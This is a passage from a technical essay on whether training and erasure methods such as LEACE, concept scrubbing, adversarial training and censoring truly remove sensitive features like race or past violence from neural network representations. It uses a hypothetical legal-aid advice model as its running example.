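Over longer runs, weight decay is selective. A weight matrix's *rank* is the number of independent directions along which it passes information. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that moderate decay lowered the rank while preserving the strongest directions, and that too much decay collapsed the weights. *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) proved that, under idealised conditions, the weight matrix in a two-layer network ends with a rank of at most two.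 This reduction in rank would spare features that the task uses heavily but remove a feature needed only for the designers' future plans.

### Depth and long training

Networks trained for a long time on one task lose some of the information the task does not need. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks for 90 passes through the data, with weight decay, to name the shape, texture or colour of an object in pictures where the three varied independently. Linear probes on the trained networks decoded the two irrelevant properties less accurately than probes on an untrained network, though still better than chance. In AlexNet, one of the two networks, accuracy on these properties also fell from layer to layer towards the output. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) reports a similar gradual and incomplete loss in a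 network that had to ignore distracting features of a display.

Hermann and Lampinen also found that training can weaken a feature even when it predicts the label perfectly. When shape and colour always matched, so that either was enough to give the right answer, AlexNet relied on colour, and some layers encoded shape less clearly than before training. The advice model could likewise come to encode earlier violence less clearly if injuries on the night of the killing predicted the verdicts equally well, even if nobody had trained it to disregard earlier violence.

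The strongest theoretical result of this kind concerns *neural collapse*, in which a classifier's activations for all examples with the same label shrink towards a single point. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) proves that this happens near the output of a network trained with weight decay if the network ends in at least two linear layers, its first layer is wide and its training error is low. Counterfactual augmentation gives both members of a pair the same label, so complete collapse would make their activations there identical, and no probe could tell them apart. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, 2023) reports some collapse in most inner layers too, usually more in the deeper ones. Hernández-García and colleagues trained their augmented image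 network without weight decay, so their findings don't contradict the proof.

Training on many varied pairs can also change the layers before the output layer. A difference between two files has no effect on an output layer only if the layer's weights are at right angles to that difference. Suppose the advice model's estimate of present danger depends partly on past beatings. Deleting the beatings then also moves the activations along the direction that encodes danger, which the output layer has to use. The output layer cannot become insensitive to the deletion without also becoming insensitive to danger, so some of the error remains, and gradient descent adjusts the earlier layers that combined the two. *Lavallee* depended on this connection between past violence and the reading of a threat. Training might break the connection while leaving the record of the beatings intact.

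This weakening should not happen while the training labels still depend on the feature. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026) proves that, for a linear model with normally distributed data, the encoder must then stay sensitive to the feature. The minimum sensitivity is proportional to ρ²/L², where ρ is the strength of the dependence and L is the most that the later layers can amplify a difference. Badly edited pairs leave ρ above zero, so a designer whose augmentation fails to make the model invariant may preserve the encoding by accident.

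### What the layers nearest the loss discard

Researchers can use image models trained without labels to see where in a network an invariance loss weakens features. *SimCLR*, a training method from 2020, makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and trains a network to give them similar outputs while keeping the outputs for different pictures apart. The loss acts on the output of a small extra network, the *projection head*. Developers discard the head after training and use the layers before it, called the *backbone*, because the head's output works less well for other tasks.

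In *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, Chaudhry (2026) trained networks with SimCLR and then used probes to predict how far a picture had been rotated. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

| Network and pictures | Linear probe, backbone | Linear probe, head | Neural probe, backbone | Neural probe, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 52.3 | 37.6 | 55.5 | 43.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 42.0 | 31.2 | 44.5 | 34.2 |
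| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 40.8 | 34.9 | 44.2 | 40.9 |

The head lost information about rotation in every case. In the first network, it also made what remained harder to extract, since the neural probe's advantage over the linear one grew from 3.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Chaudhry concludes that the head entangles rotation with other information more than it erases rotation. In the last row, the head reduced the spread among rotated copies of a picture about 4,000-fold, but the neural probe lost only 3.4 points, which again shows that distance is a poor measure of readability.

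Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, argue from theory that a good projection head should filter out information that isn't needed to minimise the loss. Chaudhry's tests on published models qualify this. DINO's head shrank the differences between altered copies by factors of a hundred to several thousand. The heads of VICReg and Barlow Twins, whose losses also penalise redundancy among the outputs, made the copies less similar than they were in the backbone's output. What the last layers discard therefore depends on all the terms in the loss, not just the one that rewards invariance.

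A deeper head preserves more of the feature in the earlier layers. When Chaudhry lengthened the head from one layer to three, a linear probe's accuracy fell from 64.2 to 51.1 per cent on the head but rose from 68.1 to 75.2 per cent on the backbone. A single linear layer preserves the least. Chaudhry proved that if training steadily shrinks directions that do not affect the loss, a backbone under a linear head eventually keeps only the directions that the head uses. This result applies to an advice model with one new linear layer on top, although the shrinking would be very slow at fine-tuning rates.

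These figures compare the backbone with the head, not with a backbone trained without the invariance loss, so they cannot show how much the backbone itself lost. They do suggest a precaution like the one in *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024), which adds a separate head to a music model for each transformation and trains that head to stay sensitive to it. This forces the shared layers to retain the information. The legal-aid office could similarly train its model to summarise the history of violence but disregard it when giving advice.

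### Race in aligned language models

The best-known evidence for this view in language models comes from Sun, Mao and colleagues' *Aligned but Blind* (2025). They compared the base versions of Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, with the *aligned* versions, which Meta had trained further to be helpful and to avoid harmful answers. Their 9,232 prompts came in two kinds. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that, for example, black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". Implicit prompts, which didn't mention people, asked it to assign the words "black" and "white" to the two objects.

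In the model with 70 billion weights, alignment cut the rate of biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6 to 8.13 per cent. On implicit prompts, the model paired "black" with the negative word 64.1 per cent of the time before alignment and 91.4 per cent after. Random assignment would give 50 per cent. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the aligned model's rate was only 38.5 per cent. When the prompt told it to treat black and white purely as colours, the rate was 93.6 per cent, almost the same as without the instruction.

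Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model read the words as colours, so that whatever it had learned about avoiding racial bias never came into play. They tested this in the version with 8 billion weights by *activation patching*, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model whether a neutral placeholder word refers to race or color, and record the probability of each answer.
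2. Run an implicit prompt and save the activations for "black" or "white" at one layer.
3. Ask the first question again, with the saved activations in place of the placeholder's, and record how the two probabilities change.
4. Repeat for every layer and average the changes.

The race-blindness score is the average change in the probability of "color" minus the average change in the probability of "race". If the probability of "color" rises by 0.10 on average and that of "race" falls by 0.05, the score is 0.15. A positive score means the saved activations shift the model toward answering "color", and a negative score means they shift it toward "race".

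| Model and kind of prompt | Black and white | Black and white, as colours | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, implicit | −0.022 | −0.022 | −0.038 |
| Aligned, implicit | 0.188 | 0.189 | −0.345 |
| Base, explicit | −0.051 | −0.030 | −0.042 |
| Aligned, explicit | 0.005 | 0.096 | −0.334 |

They then reintroduced race by saving the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserting them into the implicit prompts. This reduced the aligned 8-billion-parameter model's rate of biased answers from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. Insertion worked best in the early layers and did little after layer 18. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 431 examples that treated the two words as racial terms brought the rate down to 42.4 per cent. Adapting only the first 20 layers gave about the same rate, 42.3 per cent, while adapting only the last 12 gave 58.7 per cent.

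The fine-tuning also cut explicit bias from 61.1 per cent to 11.5 per cent when the researchers adapted the early layers, and to 0.5 per cent when they adapted all of them. The 0.5 per cent figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because that model failed to give a clear answer to 16.8 per cent of prompts, up from 0.7 per cent before fine-tuning.

The insertion experiment is good evidence that reading "black" and "white" as racial changes the answers. The evidence that alignment removed such a reading is weaker, because the test barely worked on the base model. That model scored −0.022 even when the prompt specified that black and white were colours, which should have produced a clearly positive score. Its scores hardly vary, perhaps because a base model is poor at answering multiple-choice questions. The gap between 0.188 and −0.022 may therefore reflect how each model answers the test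 question as much as what its activations contain.

A second test has a similar weakness. Sun and colleagues had each 70-billion-parameter model describe its own activations, and on implicit prompts the aligned model produced 74 per cent fewer descriptions that mentioned race. Alignment could have made the model less likely to mention race even if its activations still represented it. A probe trained separately on each model would avoid both problems.

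Even at face value, the scores do not show that the aligned model lost the concept of race. It registered race strongly when given names (−0.345), and its later layers responded when the researchers inserted racial activations. The ability is intact, but alignment seems to have changed how the model resolves an ambiguous word. The sharp fall in explicit bias also comes from the 70-billion-parameter model, whereas the patching comes from the 8-billion one, whose aligned version still gave biased answers to 61.1 per cent of explicit prompts. Meta's alignment was general training for a chat assistant and did not penalise differences between counterfactual pairs, so such a penalty might have a larger effect, a smaller one or none.

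### What the advice model could lose

Partial weakening fits the results from small networks and measurements of gender in fine-tuned language models. The evidence does not support complete loss, because the tree-based probe still found B, the probes still found shape and texture, and the aligned Llama model still recognised race from a name. An advice model fine-tuned for a few thousand steps from a pretrained language model would very probably still encode a beating that the file describes in plain words.

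Invariance training is more likely to weaken a model's recognition of a feature when the evidence for it is ambiguous. A hospital record may mention a broken nose without saying how it happened, and a model trained to disregard past violence might come to treat the injury as an accident. If the designers later reconnected the feature, the model would respond to files that state the violence openly and miss those that only imply it. A probe trained only on explicit files would not reveal the problem, so the designers would need to test ambiguous files separately, before and after the invariance training.

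## The view that a feature must be erased directly from the representation

Under either view so far, designers cannot guarantee in advance how much of a feature will survive output-level training, because that depends on the starting weights, the learning rates and the length of training. The legal-aid office would have to train its model first and then measure what remained of the feature. Advocates of erasure instead propose editing the activations directly, with an operation whose effect they can prove beforehand.

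People who hold this view mainly argue that erasing a feature from a representation also constrains models built on that representation later. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *data producer*, who turns texts or images into representations, from the *data consumers*, who train their own models on them. If the producer makes the representations fair, that constraint applies to every consumer's model, whatever its task. An output-level penalty constrains only one output. Suppose the office later attaches a second output layer to the advice model, to predict sentences after a conviction. The self-defence training did not cover that task, so the new layer could use information about earlier violence from layer 20. If the designers had erased the feature there, the same limit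 would apply to both output layers.

Hiring experiments give this view some practical support. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen job applicants whose race and gender showed only in details such as names. Telling the models not to discriminate worked when the prompts were simple. But when the researchers added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of black and female candidates. They then edited the activations of four open models at every layer, moving them along a race direction and a gender direction to the midpoint between the two groups. The differences fell below 2.5 points in every test, even when the only sign of race was membership of a college's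 alumni network. Scores on MMLU fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

Karvonen and Marks compared editing activations with giving instructions in a prompt, so their results don't show that editing works better than the training methods described earlier. They also did not try to remove race and gender from the models altogether. Designers who want to promise removal need to define it and prove that their method achieves it.

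### Guardedness

A representation *guards* a feature against a class of probes if no probe in the class achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. *Linear guardedness* means that this holds for linear probes under every convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss of the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their two losses. The losses that researchers normally use to train linear probes are convex.

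Let x be the list of activations for a case summary, and let z be 1 if the summary mentions earlier violence and 0 if it does not. Let p be the share of summaries that mention it, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations with and without it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that the following conditions are equivalent:

- No linear probe predicts z with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
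- The two averages, μ₁ and μ₀, are equal.
- The feature z has zero covariance with every activation.
- Every linear predictor, whatever its task, has the same average output in both groups.

The second and third conditions are equivalent because Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀). The fourth is the data producer's promise to consumers who use linear models.

The proof that equal averages defeat every linear probe is short. It uses *Jensen's inequality*, which says that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. Take any linear probe, with output b + w·x, and let L be its loss:

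average of L(b + w·x, z) ≥ average of L(b + w·μ_z, z)

The right-hand side replaces each summary's activations with the average for its group, μ_z. This step works because a linear probe's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average activations. If μ₁ and μ₀ are equal, the right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives every summary the same answer. So the original probe does no better than the best constant guess.

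The proof of the converse starts with a logistic probe that gives every summary the probability p, the best constant guess under cross-entropy loss. The gradient of its expected loss with respect to the probe's weights w is −Cov(x, z). If the averages differ, this gradient is not zero, so a small step in the direction of the covariance lowers the probe's expected loss below that of the constant guess.

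### The LEACE map

Many edits make the averages equal, including one that sets every activation to zero. *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, changes the activations as little as possible. Among all edits that multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant, it has the smallest mean squared change. Belrose and colleagues derived it as a formula, so nobody has to train it:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

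Here μ is the overall average, W is a matrix that whitens the activations, P is a projection and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The calculation has four steps:

1. *Centre* the activations by subtracting their overall average.
2. *Whiten* them, which means combining them into new coordinates that each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other.
3. *Project* out the direction in which the whitened activations covary with the feature.
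4. *Unwhiten* what is left by reversing the second step, and add the average back.

The arithmetic can be done by hand for an invented layer with two activations, x₁ and x₂. Suppose half the summaries mention earlier violence. The average activations are (1, 0) for those summaries and (−1, 0) for the rest, so the feature shifts only the average of x₁. Over all summaries, the covariance matrix of x₁ and x₂ is [[2, 0.5], [0.5, 1]].

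The overall average is already zero, so centring changes nothing. One way to whiten is to keep y₂ = x₂ and set y₁ = (x₁ − 0.5x₂)/√1.75. Subtracting 0.5x₂ removes the correlation between the two, and dividing by √1.75 gives y₁ a variance of 1. (Belrose and colleagues use a symmetric whitening matrix, but every choice leads to the same final map.) In the new coordinates the group averages are about (0.76, 0) and (−0.76, 0). They differ only in y₁, so the projection sets y₁ to zero. Reversing the whitening gives x₁ = √1.75·y₁ + 0.5y₂, which is now 0.5x₂. The complete map is:

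(x₁, x₂) → (0.5x₂, x₂)

LEACE changes a file's activations from (3, 1) to (0.5, 1). It replaces the first activation with its best linear prediction from the second, which is 0.5x₂ because their covariance divided by the variance of x₂ is 0.5. Both groups had an average x₂ of 0, so both now average (0, 0) and the layer is linearly guarded.

Setting x₁ to zero would also guard the feature, but the mean squared change would be 2 instead of 1.75. LEACE makes a smaller change because it keeps the part of x₁ that x₂ predicts, which has the same average for files with and without earlier violence. A version called Oracle LEACE uses the correct label for each file to make an even smaller change. Here it would subtract 1 from x₁ for files with earlier violence and add 1 for the others, for a mean squared change of 1. But a lawyer would have to label each new file before the model could process it.

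Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that directional ablation using the direction between two group averages is the same as LEACE when the activations are already centred and white. The theorem does not apply to the edit in the hiring experiment, because Karvonen and Marks rescaled their directions by the spread of each activation but did not reverse the rescaling afterwards. The group averages therefore generally still differ a little after their edit.

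### Earlier erasers and one that protects the task

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, the first widely used linear eraser. The method trains a linear probe, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats with a new probe on what is left. One round is not enough in the two-activation example. A least-squares probe for earlier violence weights the activations in the ratio 1 to −0.5, because x₂ helps cancel some of the noise in x₁. If the designers remove that direction, the difference between the group averages only shrinks from (2, 0) to (0.4, 0.8). A second round would remove the only direction left, and with it everything else the layer encoded.

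*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) replaced the repeated rounds with a game in which a projection is optimized to raise a probe's loss while the probe is trained to lower it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) reported that a single removal of the direction between the group averages guarded the feature about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection. The theorem of Belrose and colleagues explains this result, because removing that direction makes the averages equal.

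LEACE keeps the activations close to their original values, but its changes don't depend on how the model uses them. If the activations that encode earlier violence also help to predict the verdict, erasing that feature weakens the prediction. To avoid this, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, which guards the feature while keeping the covariance between the activations and the task label unchanged. If both activations in the example have a covariance of 0.4 with the success of the claim, three erasers compare as follows.

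| Eraser | Output | Mean squared change | Covariance with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set x₁ to zero | (0, x₂) | 2 | (0, 0.4) |
| LEACE | (0.5x₂, x₂) | 1.75 | (0.2, 0.4) |
| SPLINCE | (x₂, x₂) | 2 | (0.4, 0.4) |

All three outputs depend only on x₂, so a linear output layer trained from scratch on any of them, with no penalty on large weights, would make the same predictions. Holstege and colleagues prove this for any erasers that remove the same directions. SPLINCE is more useful when the later layers keep their old weights, as when someone edits layer 20 of a trained model. Even then, the later layers may not benefit from the covariance SPLINCE preserves, because they are nonlinear.

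No eraser can meet both conditions if the feature and the task covary with the activations in the same direction. If success had covaried only with x₁ in the example, removing all linear information about earlier violence would also have removed all linear information about success. When the feature and the task only partly overlap, separating them before erasure may help. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, trained a transformation to separate them before applying existing erasers. Accuracy in the classifier's worst-performing group rose by an average of 21.89 points, while the unwanted feature remained about as readable.

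### Gender in biographies

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies labelled with each person's gender and profession. They took BERT's final-layer activations for a marker that stands for the whole text, erased gender from them, and used linear classifiers to predict profession. After the erasure, linear probes predicted gender only at chance accuracy. The adversarial method brought accuracy near chance with a similarly small edit but took about a hundred times as long, and nullspace projection did not bring it near chance.

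The measure of bias was the difference in how often the profession classifier was right about women and about men in the same profession, combined over all professions.

| Activations and classifier | Accuracy on professions, per cent | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 79.3 | 0.198 |
| Gender erased | 77.3 | 0.084 |
| Gender erased, classifier refitted | 78.1 | 0.158 |

Erasure cut the gap by more than half and lowered accuracy by two points. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited activations, about two-thirds of the improvement disappeared. This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem concerns women and men overall, while the gap compares them within each profession, where a feature can stay readable after erasure.

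The refitted classifier is a serious problem for the argument about data consumers. The producer's edit should constrain precisely those consumers who train a new classifier on the erased activations. Their classifier would have equal average outputs for women and men, but would still recognise nurses or surgeons less reliably for one gender than for the other.

### Erasing at every layer

Erasing a feature at layer 20 does not guard it at layer 21. In the toy layer described above, only the product of two activations reveals earlier violence. The group averages are already equal, so LEACE would leave the layer unchanged. If the next layer computes that product, a linear probe can read the feature there. The data processing inequality is consistent with this, because an edit can achieve linear guardedness without removing all the information.

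Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer. Scrubbing fits a map at the first layer, applies it, passes the edited activations to the second layer, fits the next map there, and continues to the top. Each edit changes the activations in the layers above, so maps that were all fitted on the unedited model may fail when applied together. In early trials some models' activations grew without limit, since LEACE can enlarge activations in some directions. The researchers fixed this by blending LEACE, where necessary, with an eraser that never enlarges them. The blend still guards the feature, because any weighted average of two guarding maps also guards it.

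They used scrubbing to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. The table gives each model's error in predicting text, in bits per byte, so lower is better. The random control removes the same number of directions at each layer, chosen at random. SAL (spectral attribute removal) is an older erasure method that also guarantees linear guardedness but ignores correlations between activations.

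| Model | No edit | Random control | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. That is probably right, but the reliance may be weaker than their results suggest. LEACE and SAL both prevent linear classifiers from recovering the same feature, yet SAL does much more damage, so a large share of its effect must come from harm to other information. Some of LEACE's effect could come from such harm too. The random control is a weak check on this, because a few random directions out of thousands carry little of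 the activations' variation. After scrubbing with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than a rule that uses only the frequency of each word piece, which scores 2.66, and a designer who wanted to keep using the model could not accept that much damage.

An experiment that erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time gives a clearer idea of where a model uses a feature. Erasure with LEACE had little effect on BERT's predictions of missing words until layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, but linear probes predict parts of speech best from earlier layers. Nullspace projection had its largest effect at layer 6. However, it removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, while LEACE removed only 17 dimensions, so its effect is hard to attribute to parts of speech.

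Erasing the earlier-violence feature should harm the advice model far less than erasing part of speech would, because it is a much narrower feature and every sentence needs nouns and verbs. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower concepts. Labelling is difficult in practice, because nobody can say which words of a case file "contain" a history of beatings, whereas software can tag every word as a noun or a verb. Karvonen and Marks consider this need for word-by-word labels a limit on using LEACE in modern language models. Their method avoids the need by averaging activations over all the words in each group of texts.

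### What the guarantee covers

The theorem covers only the layers where someone has applied the map. Even under scrubbing, the network can rebuild the feature between edits and use it there. The map also leaves the weights unchanged, so the ability to recognise a beating is still in the model, and whoever controls the model can remove the map.

Within an edited layer, LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes. This gap is significant for the advice model because *Lavallee* made past violence relevant to how a court reads a threat. As in the toy layer, the activations could reveal the beatings only in combination with a recent threat, and LEACE would then leave the activations unchanged. Critics of erasure emphasize this kind of nonlinear recovery. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the representation, unless its designer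 knows in detail how the data were generated. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proposes a method that would block them all, but proves this only under ideal conditions.

Guardedness also limits how far a probe can reduce its average loss, but it doesn't limit the probe's accuracy. For example, an activation could be 1 for nine in ten files with earlier violence and −9 for the tenth, with the signs reversed for files without it. Both groups average zero, so the feature is linearly guarded, and a probe trained to the lowest possible loss gives every file the same answer. Yet the rule "above zero means earlier violence" is right 90 per cent of the time. For the same reason, an advice model with equal average scores for two groups could still put more of one group than the other above the threshold for taking a case.

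The averages are equal only on the data used to fit the map. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, stress that a linear probe trained to its optimum on the same data must perform at chance, so its failure is no evidence about new cases. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) used LEACE to remove language identity from Llama 3.1 8B's sentence representations. Sentences in the languages used for fitting became mixed together, but those in other languages still clustered somewhat by language.

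This is a practical problem because case files are scarce. Belrose and colleagues fitted their maps for scrubbing on about four million word pieces. The legal-aid office might have two thousand labelled summaries, each represented by four thousand activations. Those summaries would not vary along at least two thousand directions, and LEACE leaves such directions unchanged. A new file could differ from the old ones along those directions, and its history of violence could be detectable from that difference.

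Luo and colleagues deal with the problem of new data by training a representation on one part of the data, training an adversary to predict the protected attribute from that representation, and testing the adversary on the other part. They use the result to calculate an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on how much any later model's rate of positive predictions could differ between groups. If the limit is too high, the procedure returns no representation. The procedure assumes that the adversary is close to the best possible one. With only two thousand summaries, the office might not get a representation back.

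## The objection that erased features can still be recovered

Sceptics say that erasure often hides a feature instead of removing it, which is the same complaint that advocates of erasure make about output-level training. In their view, most methods that work on the representation put the feature into a form that one kind of probe can't read, but a different probe often still can. If the sceptics are right, designers who promised to remove earlier violence from the advice model promised too much. Any who wanted it back after *Lavallee* might find that more of it remained than they expected.

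An invented layer with one activation shows how an erased feature can still be recovered. The activation is −1 or 1 for files without earlier violence and −3 or 3 for files with it, with each sign equally common. Both groups average zero, so the layer is linearly guarded and LEACE would leave it unchanged. But the absolute value is 1 in the first group and 3 in the second, so a probe that ignores the sign is always right. As in the toy layer where only a product revealed the feature, the next layer could compute the absolute value, and a linear probe could then read the feature there.

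Keeping only the sign of each value would solve the problem in this example. It turns −3 into −1 and 3 into 1, so the two groups then have the same distribution and no probe of any kind can separate them. In a real layer, an eraser would have to match two distributions over thousands of activations, which is much harder than matching two averages.

He and colleagues used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from the representations that four vision models computed for photographs of faces. On new photographs, linear probes did little better than guessing, with average ranking scores between 0.538 and 0.554, where guessing would score 0.5. Small neural networks used as probes scored between 0.863 and 0.903. A designer who tested only with linear probes would have badly overestimated how much LEACE removed.

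### Training a network against a probe

Adversarial training can use a stronger probe. The network and the probe have separate objectives:

probe: minimise L(probe(h), z)

network: minimise L(answer(h), y) − λ L(probe(h), z)

Here h is the representation, y is the correct answer, z is the feature and L is the ordinary prediction error. The network is trained to give right answers while making the probe wrong, and λ sets the weight of the second goal. In practice, one training step can serve both objectives if a *gradient reversal layer* is placed between the network and the probe. This layer multiplies the probe's gradient by −λ as it passes back to the network, so the network changes in a way that hurts the probe instead of helping it.

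Unlike LEACE, this procedure has no formula that guarantees the result. Developers usually judge it by the accuracy of the probe used in training, which is hard to interpret because the representation keeps changing while the probe learns. The probe might fail because the feature is gone, or because the network has moved it to where the probe's current weights do not detect it. Developers can distinguish these cases by training a fresh probe after the network has stopped changing.

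Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on small networks that read tweets. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a happy or a sad emoji, and another was whether it had mentioned another user. The features were the tweet writer's race, gender and age, with dialect standing in for race. The researchers balanced the data so that guessing would score 50 per cent on every task and feature.

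For emoji and race, a fresh probe could still detect race after the training probe's accuracy had fallen to 49.0 per cent, which looked like complete success. The fresh probe had the same design and scored 56.0 per cent when trained and tested on the same tweets. It scored 59.7 per cent on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. The table gives the fresh probe's accuracy in each setting.

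| Task and feature | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed some of the information in every case, but never all of it. Elazar and Goldberg then tried larger training probes, higher values of λ and several probes at once. Using five probes together lowered the first figure to 54.8 per cent, but with ten the network could not learn its main task. More of the feature survived when it was correlated with the task. When one dialect supplied 80 per cent of the tweets in one emoji class and 20 per cent in the other, a fresh probe reached 60.6 per cent after adversarial training, and larger training probes left even more of the feature recoverable.

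In a follow-up, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), a team that included Elazar, questioned how much a fresh probe's success means. They repeated the experiments on the mention task and found that the fresh probe did poorly on new tweets and on text from other domains, so it had apparently relied on patterns peculiar to the original sample. The earlier result still shows that a training probe at chance doesn't prove the feature was removed, but a fresh probe a few points above chance doesn't prove the feature is usable unless the probe also works on new data.

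*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same method to a much larger model, with a similar outcome. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to summarise hospital notes while a training probe tried to read the patient's recorded race from the final layer's activations at the last word piece of the prompt. With five equally common categories, guessing scores 20 per cent. At the best checkpoint, newly trained probes scored 20.3 and 20.6 per cent. But when the researchers averaged the activations over the whole prompt, a linear probe still scored about 32 per cent. Aiming the adversarial training at this average instead lowered the score to only 30.8 per cent at best.

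The success at the last word piece was also modest and short-lived. Fresh probes had scored only about 22 or 23 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, so there was little to remove, and when training continued from 1,200 steps to 2,000, a neural probe's accuracy rose from 20.6 to 22.8 per cent. The legal-aid office would face the same difficulty, because its model would compute separate activations for every word piece of a long file. Failing to recover the feature at the last word piece would not show that it was gone from the activations at "broken nose".

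### Censoring the information itself

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, compared adversarial training with a second method and called both *censoring*. The second, *information-theoretic censoring*, has no opposing probe. It trains the network to maximise:

I(h; y) − β I(h; x) − λ I(h; z)

I(a; b) is the *mutual information* between a and b, the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term rewards a representation for carrying information about the answer. The second penalises any information about the input x, and the third penalises information about the feature. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximation. The approximation includes a second network, a *decoder*, that reconstructs the input from the representation and the feature together. Because the decoder receives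 the feature separately, the representation does not need to carry it.

Song and Shmatikov also built an attack called *de-censoring*. The attacker first trains a separate network to predict the sensitive feature from their own labelled dataset. They then train a simple transformation of the censored representation to approximate what this network would compute for the same input, and train a probe on the result. The transformation adds no information about the feature, but it can make the remaining information easier for the probe to use.

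The table gives the probes' accuracy, in per cent, on two image datasets. In UTKFace, the network was trained to recognise gender from faces and the probe was trained to predict race. In Places365, the network was trained to tell indoor from outdoor scenes and the probe was trained to predict which of 365 types a scene belonged to.

| | UTKFace, race | Places365, scene type |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the commonest class | 42.52 | 1.37 |
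| No censoring | 62.18 | 31.03 |
| Adversarial censoring | 53.28 | 12.56 |
| Adversarial, then de-censoring | 59.38 | 19.71 |
| Information-theoretic censoring | 53.30 | 2.29 |
| Information-theoretic, then de-censoring | 54.31 | 3.10 |

The results for race support the sceptics. Adversarial censoring appeared to remove almost half of the probe's advantage over guessing, and de-censoring restored about two-thirds of what it had removed. The scene results are an exception. Information-theoretic censoring left a probe less than one point above guessing, and de-censoring recovered less than one further point, while accuracy on indoor and outdoor scenes fell only from 91.41 to 89.82 per cent. Song and Shmatikov say this method resists de-censoring better because the second term of its objective makes the network discard information about the input in general as well as the listed feature.

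That term can also badly reduce the model's accuracy on its main task. In a third dataset, the network identified people from photographs of their heads, and the sensitive feature was whether two heads came from the same photograph. Information-theoretic censoring cut accuracy on the main task from 77.34 to 29.64 per cent, yet a probe could still detect the sensitive feature 82.02 per cent of the time, compared with 68.50 per cent for guessing. We therefore can't assume that the success with scenes would extend to earlier violence, because judging a self-defence claim needs most of the file, while deciding whether a picture shows a room or a field may need very little of the picture.

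Every method of this kind also needs a list of features to censor and training examples of each. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race. Probes then trained on all four races in the test still predicted race from these classifiers with 60.8 to 62.0 per cent accuracy, almost as well as from a network trained on faces of every race. Similarly, if designers listed assaults but overlooked a pattern of threats, a probe could still detect the threats.

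### Re-using the layers of a censored model

A probe leaves the network unchanged, but someone who has the network's weights can also retrain it. Song and Shmatikov call this *re-purposing*. They kept the layers of a trained network up to a certain point, attached a new classifier and trained the combined network on a small dataset labelled with the sensitive feature. They compared the result with a network trained from scratch on the same data.

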